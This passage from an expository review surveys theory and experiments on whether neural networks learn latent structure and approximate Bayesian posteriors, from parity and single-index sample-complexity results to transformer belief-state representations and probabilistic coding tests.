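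Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on 10 to 30 bits with two to four of them secret. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every size of problem in at least a fifth of the runs. The error typically stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Measurements showed the weights moving steadily towards the solution while the error was still flat, so a network can be making progress on the latent structure when its predictions are no better than guessing. Two other results suggest that the networks were not searching blindly until they got lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times, even when they saw different examples.

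Gradient training mostly wastes data. For three secret bits, it takes about a billion elementary operations per neuron (a million examples of 1,000 bits each). Trying all 166 million sets takes about as many operations, and so does Gaussian elimination, the linear algebra that solves noiseless parity. Elimination needs about 1,000 examples because it does not use the fact that the set is small. With ten secret bits, elimination takes the same amount of computation as before, but exhaustive search has to try about $10^{23}$ sets and gradient training needs about $10^{27}$ examples.

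### One hidden direction

Parity is an extreme case because it gives the learner no partial credit. Single-index models let theorists vary the amount. The input $x$ is again $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the label is $g(z)$ with $z = w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a secret vector of length 1 and $g$ is a fixed function. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) show in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that exhaustive search can find $w$ from on the order of $d$ examples, whatever $g$ is.

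For one-pass SGD, which uses each example once, the number of examples needed depends on a property of $g$ called the information exponent, $k$ (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020, *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*). It is defined using the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is normal. The exponent $k$ is the degree of the first one that correlates with $g(z)$. The function $z^3$ increases with $z$, so it correlates with $z$ and has $k=1$. Subtracting $3z$ removes this correlation, and $z^3-3z$ has $k=3$. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD needs about $d$ examples for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for $k\ge 3$, up to logarithmic factors.

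A rough calculation shows where the power comes from. Let $m$ be the correlation between the student's weight vector, also kept at length 1, and $w$. A random start gives $m \approx 1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. For $k\ge 2$, the average gradient pulls the weights towards $w$ with a strength proportional to $m^{k-1}$, which is tiny at first. A step of size $\eta$ therefore raises $m$ by about $\eta\, m^{k-1}$. Each example also pushes the weights in a random direction, with a squared length of about $\eta^2 d$, and rescaling them to length 1 then shrinks $m$ by about $\eta^2 d\,m/2$. The pull wins only if $\eta$ is no larger than about $m^{k-2}/d$. At that step size, the number of steps needed to double $m$ is

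$$\frac{m}{\eta\, m^{k-1}} \approx \frac{d}{m^{2(k-2)}} = d\cdot d^{\,k-2} = d^{\,k-1}.$$

For $k=2$, every doubling takes about $d$ steps, and the number of doublings grows like $\log d$. For $k\ge3$, the early doublings take most of the steps, because the pull gets much stronger as $m$ grows. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=3$, the student needs about a million examples, though about a thousand would be enough in principle. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the final approach takes only about $d$ examples, so nearly all the data go into getting a first rough estimate of the direction. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives the same rate, roughly $d^{k-1}$ steps for $k\ge2$, for plain SGD, which does not rescale the weights.

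### Using the same examples twice

One-pass SGD needs the million examples for $z^3-3z$ because of how it uses the labels. A label above 2 can occur only if $z$ is above 2, so the average input among examples with such labels would point along $w$. A number of examples of order $d$ is enough to find $w$ this way. One-pass SGD on the squared error cannot exploit this because its gradient uses each label only by multiplying it by some function of the input. The label $y$ is uncorrelated with $z$, but its cube is correlated with $z$ (the mean of $z\,y^3$ is 324).

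Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent, $k^*$, as the smallest information exponent that transforming the label can produce. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Damian and colleagues prove that when $k^*$ is above 2, statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages over examples, need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples to run efficiently. They also give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about that many.

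| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples needed in principle | One-pass SGD | Efficient statistical-query algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh z$ | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |

The numbers are orders of magnitude for $d=1{,}000$, with constants left out.

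Repeating examples can make gradient training transform the labels. After a step on an example $(x, y)$, the weights contain a multiple of $y\,x$. When the same $x$ is used again, the neuron's weighted sum includes a multiple of $y\,|x|^2$, and $|x|^2$ is about $d$. The neuron's nonlinearity therefore acts on the label and produces powers of $y$. A fresh example would not have this effect. Dandi and colleagues tested this with $d=5{,}000$, batches of 15,000 examples and the target $z^3-3z$. When gradient descent reused one batch, the weights were clearly correlated with the hidden direction after two steps. With a new batch at each step, it learned nothing, even though it used more data. Neither version found the direction for an even target of degree 4, and Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps is enough for even targets in this setting.

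Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that the weight on the higher powers of $y$ also depends on the learning rate of the first step on each batch. If this rate is too small, the powers have almost no effect and the number of examples needed returns to $d^{k-1}$. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training acts like inference. A posterior has no learning rate, and seeing the same example twice would not change it, because the repetition adds no evidence. The second pass helps because it extracts information already in the data that the first pass could not use.

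More recent work has brought networks closer to the limits in the table:

- Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, prove that training on the whole dataset at every step needs only about $d$ examples for a quadratic target cut off at large values, where one-pass SGD needs $d\log d$. With the ordinary quadratic, the same training procedure gains nothing.
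- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, cover polynomial targets with several hidden directions. A two-layer network trained one layer at a time needs close to $d$ examples, provided that all the directions are detectable from the start. Training of the first layer has to stop at the right time, since too few steps leave noise in the weights and too many make every neuron settle on the strongest directions.
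- Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, reach the statistical-query limit for every generative exponent. Their method perturbs the weights in a carefully designed way, and they explain why ordinary one-pass training would need at least about $d^{k^*-1}$ examples when $k^*$ is above 2.

These results show what gradient methods can do with suitable settings, but are weaker evidence of what a standard training run will do. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks on parities in which about half the bits were secret. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers sometimes did worse when they had more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, which suggests slower optimisation rather than worse generalisation. The feedforward networks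 improved steadily with more data, but the two designs also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

### Other algorithms fall short too

In the last row of the table, for $z^2e^{-z^2}$, a thousand examples contain enough information, but efficient statistical-query algorithms need about a million, and reusing data does not close this gap. Similar gaps occur in problems unrelated to neural networks. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes a standard example, the planted clique. Someone links each pair of $n$ people with probability one half, then secretly picks a group and links all its members to each other. Exhaustive search can find the group once it has slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ members, which is about 40 for a million people. The known efficient algorithms need a group of order $\sqrt n$, or about a thousand.

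Noise widens the gap because it defeats plain Gaussian elimination. If one parity label in ten is wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is below $10^{-45}$. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe any algorithm that learns parities from noisy labels needs a number of steps that grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption. *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (2026) describes a similar conjectured gap for a related problem with noisy parity measurements.

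Noise can also make easy single-index models hard to learn. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) studies even functions $g$ with a generative exponent of 2. At a low signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$, about $d/\lambda$ examples are enough in principle. For most of these functions that have no correlation with $z^2-1$, the best algorithm in a broad iterative class needs about $d/\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm needs about $10{,}000\,d$ examples instead of $100\,d$.

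Nobody has proved these problems hard for every efficient algorithm. The bounds cover particular classes, such as statistical queries or low-degree polynomials of the data, and *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) treats low-degree bounds as conjectural evidence because the general rule has counterexamples. Gaussian elimination solves parity efficiently despite the statistical-query bound. Damian and colleagues mention another exception, lattice reduction, which recovers $w$ from exact values of $|w\cdot x|$ with the fewest examples possible. Both methods need exactly correct labels. On many of these problems, gradient training with reused data comes close to the best known general methods that tolerate noise, though it is far from the ideal posterior.

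The hardest targets may also be unusual. Defilippis and colleagues note that, apart from parity-like problems, functions with a generative exponent above 2 depend on finely tuned cancellations, and small changes often make them easy to learn. The function $z^3-3z$ is similarly fragile for one-pass SGD. Changing the 3 to 2.9 lowers the information exponent to 1, although the restored correlation is weak.

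### Structure that comes in layers

Gradient training does much better when finding one part of the structure helps it to find the next. Abbe and colleagues compare two targets built from four secret bits among $d$, again written as +1 and −1:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

In the first target, $z_1$ correlates with the label by itself. Once the network responds to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to find, and so on. The second target has no such intermediate terms, so the network has to find all four bits at once. The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new variables that a learner must find together when it adds the terms in the best order. It is 1 for the first target and 4 for the second. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps. For $d=1{,}000$, that is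 about a thousand steps for the first target and a billion for the second. They prove a version of this for a class of targets with normal inputs and a modified training procedure.

They also conjectured that reusing data could reduce the number of examples needed to no lower than about $d^{\text{leap}/2}$. Dandi and colleagues disproved this with the two-step result above. *The Generative Leap* (2025) therefore extends the generative exponent to targets with several hidden directions that a learner can find one after another.

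*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetti et al., 2023) studies a richer hierarchy, the random hierarchy model, which works like a small grammar. A class label expands into a string of $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels, giving an input of $d=s^L$ symbols. Each label or symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, or synonyms, which are picked at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols share an expansion. The network is trained only on the bottom row and the class label, so the symbols in between are latent variables.

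With $n_c$ classes, deep networks learned to classify the inputs from about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L = n_c\, d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$$

examples, a power of the input length. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number proportional to the total number of possible inputs, $n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$, which grows exponentially with $d$. Take 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol and expansions into pairs. With three levels, $P^*$ is 4,096, and there are about 17 million possible inputs. With a fourth level, $P^*$ rises to 32,768 and the number of inputs to about $3\times10^{14}$.

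The networks find the hidden symbols through correlations. Synonymous pairs at the bottom level have the same correlation with the class label, because the label is related to them only through the symbol they stand for. Pairs that stand for different symbols usually have slightly different correlations. A network can therefore group the synonyms, replace each pair with its hidden symbol and repeat this on a string half as long. Each extra level of the grammar averages over $m$ random expansions, which divides the squared correlation by about $m$. Detecting the correlation above the sampling noise then takes $m$ times as many examples, which produces the factor $m^L$. Cagnetti and colleagues found that the networks learned the task at about the same number of examples at which their internal activations stopped changing when synonyms were swapped. This is evidence for inference in representations,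 at least in the sense that the activations encode latent variables.

The mechanism depends on the random rules leaving some correlation with the label at every level, so a hierarchy alone is not enough. The parity of all $n$ bits is also hierarchical, since one can take the parity of each pair, then of each pair of results, and so on up a tree, but no pair of bits correlates with the final answer. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model with exactly this tree shape. Its loss has no bad local minima of the usual kind, yet gradient descent cannot learn parities in a reasonable number of steps. From one partly trained state, there is a downhill path, but the loss along it falls roughly no faster than the distance moved raised to the power $n/2$. For 100 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by about $10^{-50}$.

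## Experiments on small models where the exact posterior is known

The theoretical results above concern how a network learns the rules behind a dataset. Experiments can show whether a network that has learned those rules infers the hidden variables behind each new sequence. Researchers invent a process with hidden states, generate sequences from it and train a network to predict each next token. Because they know the rules, they can compute the exact posterior over the hidden states after every token. They compare the network's predictions with the posterior predictive to test for inference in its outputs, and its activations with the posterior to test for inference in its representations.

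A perfectly trained network would output the posterior predictive, since no other forecast has a lower expected loss. When each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task, the prior is the distribution of tasks in training. In 2022, Xie and colleagues used a related argument to explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to adapt to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The argument from expected loss holds for every architecture, so we can't use it to determine which networks come close to the posterior predictive in practice.

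### How close the forecasts come

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured this on four tasks. In one of them, each sequence uses a new secret code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 partners. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ such codes, so a network cannot memorise them. Once a sequence has revealed ten pairs, each of the ten remaining partners has a 10% chance of matching the next new symbol. A transformer's forecasts had an average KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats from the exact ones. This is less impressive than it may seem given the number of codes, because the list of partners already used is a sufficient statistic. A network makes ideal forecasts if it spreads its probability evenly over the unused partners, much like the person with the counter and the card in the two-coin game.

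The second task involves a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random from step to step and affects which symbol appears. Agarwal and colleagues used five hidden states and five symbols, and drew new transition and emission probabilities for every sequence. They gave the network these probabilities at the start of the sequence, so it had to infer the current state but not the rules. They trained a transformer on sequences with 20 predictions and compared the entropy of its forecasts (their uncertainty in bits) with the exact value. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length and 0.029 bits at 50 predictions, which suggests that the network learned a procedure that mostly works on longer sequences. When they trained a version without attention in the top two layers, the error was 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions but 1.79 bits at 50, where the maximum possible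 error is 2.32 bits. A network can therefore match the posterior closely over the range it was trained on without having learned a general method for updating it.

Entropy is an incomplete measure, since a forecast of 80% heads has the same entropy as one of 80% tails. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full forecasts on this task. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability given to any event) of 0.018. These averages are not quite consistent, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to about 0.007 when the average divergence is that small. But even a distance of 0.018 is a difference of less than two percentage points.

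The latent variable in their third task is continuous. It consists of three regression weights, drawn from a standard normal distribution for each sequence. After six noisy input–output pairs, the network forecasts the output for a new input as probabilities over 41 bins. The transformer's forecasts were 0.034 nats from the exact predictive distribution, compared with 0.22 nats for a feedforward network of matched size. Agarwal and colleagues call the transformer's inference "exact", but that term is too strong here because the divergence was about 40 times as large as on the secret codes.

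The last task involves no uncertainty. The network receives 16 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of a given cue. The table compares four architectures on this task and the first two. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, Mamba is a newer recurrent network whose input determines what it stores, and the feedforward network receives the whole context at once.

| Architecture | Secret code: entropy error (bits) | Hidden state: entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
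|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference draws on separate abilities. The LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed, but fails when the hidden state changes or when it has to look something up by content. Mamba handles changing states well, but on recall it scored slightly lower than the transformer, even with 2.5 times as much training. This account is plausible, but the evidence for each ability comes from a single task, and the results depend on the training set-up. The transformer's error on hidden states is 0.049 bits in the comparison but 0.000075 bits in the main experiment. Both transformers had about 2.7 million weights, so tuning alone seems to have changed the error by a factor of about 650.

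### Familiar tasks and new ones

The posterior predictive depends on the prior, and a network trained on a limited set of tasks may be given a task outside that set. Suppose a network was trained only on games with coin A (80% heads) and coin B (20% heads), and is now given a coin that has landed heads 30 times in 50 flips. A Bayesian who assumes the coin is either A or B is almost certain it is A and forecasts heads at 0.80. A Bayesian who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely forecasts $31/52$, or about 0.60. The second forecast is much better for this coin, even though the first is ideal for the training distribution.

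Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning*, trained transformers on linear regression with different numbers of training tasks. With few tasks, a transformer's predictions resembled those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training tasks. Above a threshold number of tasks, they came close to those of ridge regression, which is the ideal method when the weights come from a normal distribution. The paper calls this "non-Bayesian" because the optimal predictor for a finite set of training tasks would consider only the tasks in that set. Departing from that predictor made the transformer worse at inference by the standard of the exact posterior, but it also let the transformer solve tasks it had not been trained on.

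Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both kinds of behaviour in the same network. They trained transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences where each token depends only on the one before). Three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and $2^m$ rare tasks shared the other 10%. When $m$ was small, the network's forecasts were closer to those of a Bayesian who knew only the training tasks. As $m$ grew, the forecasts moved towards those of a learner that estimates the new task from the context. The shift seems to come from having too few examples of each rare task. Over the range they could test, it disappeared when they kept the amount of data per rare task fixed, and making the networks wider only delayed it.

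They also examined how the activations represent a task. For networks trained on three tasks, they defined a task vector $\theta_k$ as the average shift in the activations, after a long context, when the sequence comes from task $k$. In most layers, the activations at position $t$ were close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative, add up to one and follow the exact posterior probabilities of the three tasks closely. The formula fits less well near the output, where it explains only 52% to 60% of the variation in the last two layers for Markov chains.

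A good fit doesn't show that later layers use these weights, so Yan and colleagues replaced them with random values and calculated what the network should forecast if it treated the new values as its posterior. For dice, the divergence between the calculated and actual forecasts fell from 0.11 nats without the replacement to 0.03 with it, and for Markov chains it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Assigning the wrong task to each direction within the same plane did not have this effect. This experiment is the stronger test of inference in representations described earlier.

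For tasks outside the training set, the network relied on other directions, nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. These encoded running statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die had come up. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated at least 84% of the benefit of context on common tasks and at most 13% on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 85% to 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones. A single network can therefore represent something like a posterior over familiar tasks and use a separate method to estimate unfamiliar ones.

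Forcing a network to represent the right latent variables does not necessarily improve its predictions. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), Mittal and colleagues tested this by adding a bottleneck to a transformer. The network had to compress the examples into a short summary and predict from only that summary and the new input, so it could not compare the new input directly with the examples. The summaries captured the latent variables, but the modified networks generally predicted no better than ordinary transformers, even on tasks that differed from those in training. They were limited by the part of the network that had to turn the latent variables into predictions.

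### Belief states on a triangle

All the tasks so far change from one sequence to the next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues instead kept the process fixed, so a network could learn its rules in training and then had to infer only the current hidden state. Optimal prediction can require a belief state, the posterior over that hidden state, and they wanted to know whether transformers represent it.

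The main example is a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its most likely token (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

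An observer starts by considering the three states equally likely. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The process may change state before the next token, so the probability of state 1 becomes $0.9\times0.85+0.05\times0.15=0.7725$, and that of each other state becomes 0.11375. If the second token is B, the observer multiplies these probabilities by the chance of B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescales the results to add up to one.

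| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Forecast of A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A, A, B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle near the first corner, and B and C do the same near the other two. Repeating these maps produces triangles within triangles, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. This intricate shape is a specific pattern that experimenters can look for.

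They trained a four-layer transformer on ten-token sequences from the process. They fed it every possible sequence and recorded the 64 activations in its last layer at each position. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that made $Wa+c$ as close as possible to $b$, where $a$ is the activations at a position and $b$ is the exact belief state there. The points $Wa+c$ reproduced the fractal. The fit was similar when they ran the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

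As with the two coins, however, anyone can work out the belief state from the forecasts alone. The probability that the next token is A is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same holds for B and C with the other states. A linear formula also recovers the belief state from the activations, which accurate forecasts do not guarantee.

A second process avoids this difficulty. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows that the next bit is the first random one and an observer who knows that it is the second both give it a 50% chance of being 1, but they make different forecasts about the bits that follow. Shai and colleagues could not recover the 36 possible belief states from any single layer, but could when they combined the activations from all the layers. Distances between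 the recovered points matched distances between belief states well ($R^2=0.95$) and distances between next-token forecasts poorly ($R^2=0.31$). The network therefore carried more information than predicting the next token requires. The evidence for a linear code is weaker than for Mess3, because a regression on at least 256 activations can easily overfit when the process can produce fewer than 1,300 different sequences of up to ten tokens. The published shuffling and hold-out checks are for Mess3.

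### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

The regression shows that belief states are present but not how the network computes them. The exact rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. A transformer layer instead processes all positions in parallel, so it cannot simply pass a belief along from token to token. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and found that attention computes an approximation:

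$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each token adds the change in belief that it would justify if it were the only evidence. If the chance of moving to each of the other states is $x$, a token's effect is multiplied by $1-3x$ at every step, and the measured attention weights fell at about this rate.

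In one version of the process, $x=0.15$ and each state has a 60% chance of emitting its own token. After the sequence A, B, the sum gives the three states probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, while the exact belief is 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. In a long run of A's, the sum for state 1 levels off at about 0.93 and the exact belief at 0.82. They differ because the sum adds a separate correction for each token, ignoring that a second A is less informative when an A is already expected. The feedforward part of the layer then transforms the approximate beliefs into a shape close to that of the exact ones.

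The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when $x$ is above 1/3. In that range, the process tends to leave its current state, so $1-3x$ is negative and a token's effect should alternate in sign from step to step, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and that adding a second head solved the problem. The formula fits best when tokens are moderately informative. So even when a network ends up with nearly exact posteriors, its internal steps can differ from Bayes' rule in ways that depend on the architecture.

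### Five processes at once

The number of possible hidden states grows quickly when several things vary at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged their outputs into a single token. At each step the network received one of 432 possible tokens, with nothing to indicate that the token had five parts. Representing a belief about every combination of hidden states takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about the five processes take two dimensions each, or ten in total. The separate beliefs lose no information as long as the processes remain independent given the tokens.

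After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 that the theory predicts for separate beliefs and far below the 135 it predicts for a joint belief. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the activations. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results even though they had more than enough for the joint belief, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the compression.

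The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs about the five processes were no longer adequate. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none, so uncertainty about which kind it was links the five beliefs. At every noise level, the networks first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better when there was a lot of noise, but stayed close to the separate beliefs when there was little. This is an inductive bias towards treating hidden causes as independent, which led the networks away from the exact posterior for part or all of training. It probably helps when the world does have separate parts. The measure is somewhat coarse, however, because the missing links between beliefs could lie in the remaining 5% of the variation.

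In the same study, linear maps also recovered all five beliefs from LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, although these networks' activations were often spread over more dimensions. Recurrent networks can therefore track a changing hidden state when the rules stay the same throughout training. In Agarwal and colleagues' task, the LSTM had to read new rules at the start of every sequence and apply them at each step, and this may be where it failed.

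### Counting evidence for a common cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traces a whole calculation through networks with only 4,051 weights. Each training example has three tokens in random order, one for a hidden cause and one for each of its two effects. Every variable is either positive or negative, and each effect matches the cause with probability $p$. With $p=0.8$, this is the two-coin game with two tosses. As each toss does in that game, each effect moves the log-odds of a positive cause up or down by a fixed amount, $\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

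The networks learned three such settings, with different symbols and $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one setting, training never included predicting the cause from both effects, so the networks had to carry the method over from the other two.

According to Mohammadpour and Franke, the calculation has three steps:

1. The vector that represents each token encodes which variable it stands for and whether its value is positive or negative.
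2. Attention roughly averages the vectors of the tokens seen so far. Along one direction, the result is positive, negative or zero, depending on which way the evidence points. Two positive effects give about the same value as one.
3. The network's last normalisation step supplies the missing count. Averaging the vectors of two different variables partly cancels the components that identify them, which makes the combined vector shorter. Normalisation divides by this smaller length and so increases the log-odds.

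The researchers tested this account by moving the activations along the evidence direction and measuring two forecasts, one for the cause and one for the effect that had not yet appeared. If $q$ is the probability of a positive cause and $p$ is the probability that the effect matches the cause, the probability of a positive effect must be $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. The forecasts changed together approximately as this formula requires, most accurately for $p=0.9$. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because moving the activations along a direction that merely correlated with the posterior would not have to change both forecasts as the formula requires.

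In the setting with missing training examples, the networks usually identified the cause as the missing variable and favoured the right value, but their log-odds after two matching effects were below $2\lambda$. The vectors shortened only about two-thirds as much as in the other settings. The networks therefore transferred the direction of the inference better than its strength. The task also required counting only to two, and Mohammadpour and Franke say their results do not transfer directly to large models.

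### Two tests for a representation of uncertainty

Researchers who model the brain had asked a similar question earlier. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from perception research. In one, the network receives two noisy cues to the same quantity, each as the activity of a simulated group of neurons, and has to estimate the quantity. As feedback, the networks received only correct answers, never probabilities. They came close to the ideal estimates in all the tasks, including at noise levels absent from training. Orhan and Ma concluded that probabilistic inference "emerges naturally" in such networks.

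The estimates alone don't show whether a network represents its uncertainty, so Orhan and Ma tested this separately. Suppose two cues give values of 10 and 12, with variances of 1 and 4. The best estimate weights each cue by the inverse of its variance, which gives 10.4 with a variance of 0.8. Combining this estimate with a third cue requires both numbers, because the variance determines how much weight the third cue should get. Orhan and Ma took the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues, froze its weights and built it into a larger network with a third cue. After they trained the remaining parts, the larger network performed almost optimally. The frozen layer must therefore have preserved information about the uncertainty.

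Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, object that a layer that copies its inputs would pass the same test, because the inputs contain everything needed to work out the variance and the newly trained parts could do the calculation. The paper therefore adds a second requirement, developing the stricter definition behind Kalburge's result described earlier. A probe should be able to recover the posterior from a probabilistic representation, but the representation should also discard whatever in the inputs is irrelevant to the posterior, which means it should be a minimal sufficient statistic.

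Researchers trained networks on three of Orhan and Ma's tasks and compared them with two benchmarks, a network that copies its inputs and one built to encode only the posterior. In the two tasks without a time element, a probe recovered the posterior reasonably well from the trained networks. But another probe recovered the original inputs about as well from the trained networks as from the copying network. The trained networks had rearranged their inputs into a form that made the answer easy to compute, without reducing those inputs to a posterior.

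On these two tasks, both pairs of researchers observed near-optimal answers and hidden layers that preserved information about uncertainty, but they disagree about whether this is enough to call the code probabilistic. The answer matters for reusing the code, because a later circuit could use an explicit mean and variance directly but would have to learn the inference again from a rearranged copy of the inputs.

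But the second requirement may be too strict for a wide layer. The trained networks had 100 inputs and 200 hidden units, and training did not reward them for discarding information. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker criterion, under which a code can contain extra information as long as a linear probe can recover the posterior. The first task, combining cues, is uninformative on this criterion because even the copying network passes. In the second task, estimating the sum of two quantities, the posterior was not significantly closer to being linearly recoverable after training than before.

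The evidence conflicts more on the third task, tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Orhan and Ma argued that a network can do this well only if it carries its uncertainty forward from step to step. Kalburge and Lengyel's recurrent networks estimated the quantity accurately, but a probe recovered the posterior from them less well than from either benchmark, and its performance worsened during training. This was true even of networks with only five hidden units, which were too small to copy all 40 measurements. The tasks differed, though, because Orhan and Ma's inputs indicated how reliable each measurement was, whereas Kalburge and Lengyel's networks had to infer the noise level from the measurements. The later result shows that accurate estimates don't guarantee a full posterior, but it doesn't prove that the earlier networks lacked one.

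The transformer experiments mostly tested whether the posterior could be recovered, so they do not show whether transformers would meet the stricter requirement. Mess3 is a poor test of this because different sequences generally lead to different beliefs, so even an ideal code would keep much of the history. The process with two random bits would be a better test because it has only 36 belief states. Yan and colleagues found that after a long series of dice rolls, the task and the last roll together accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the activations, which leaves little that could depend on the order of the earlier rolls. But when they hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, the activations encoded the whole string so far. If all balanced strings are equally likely, the position in the string and the number of open brackets are enough to predict the rest, so the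 network kept more than an ideal code would.

The transformers also had a different training objective. They were trained to predict the next token, which requires accurate probabilities, and in a process like Mess3 these depend on the whole belief state. A network trained to give one best estimate doesn't need to represent the width of the posterior unless the width affects the estimate. The training objective may therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups of experiments, but none of these studies varied it while keeping the task and architecture the same.

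### From small processes to large models

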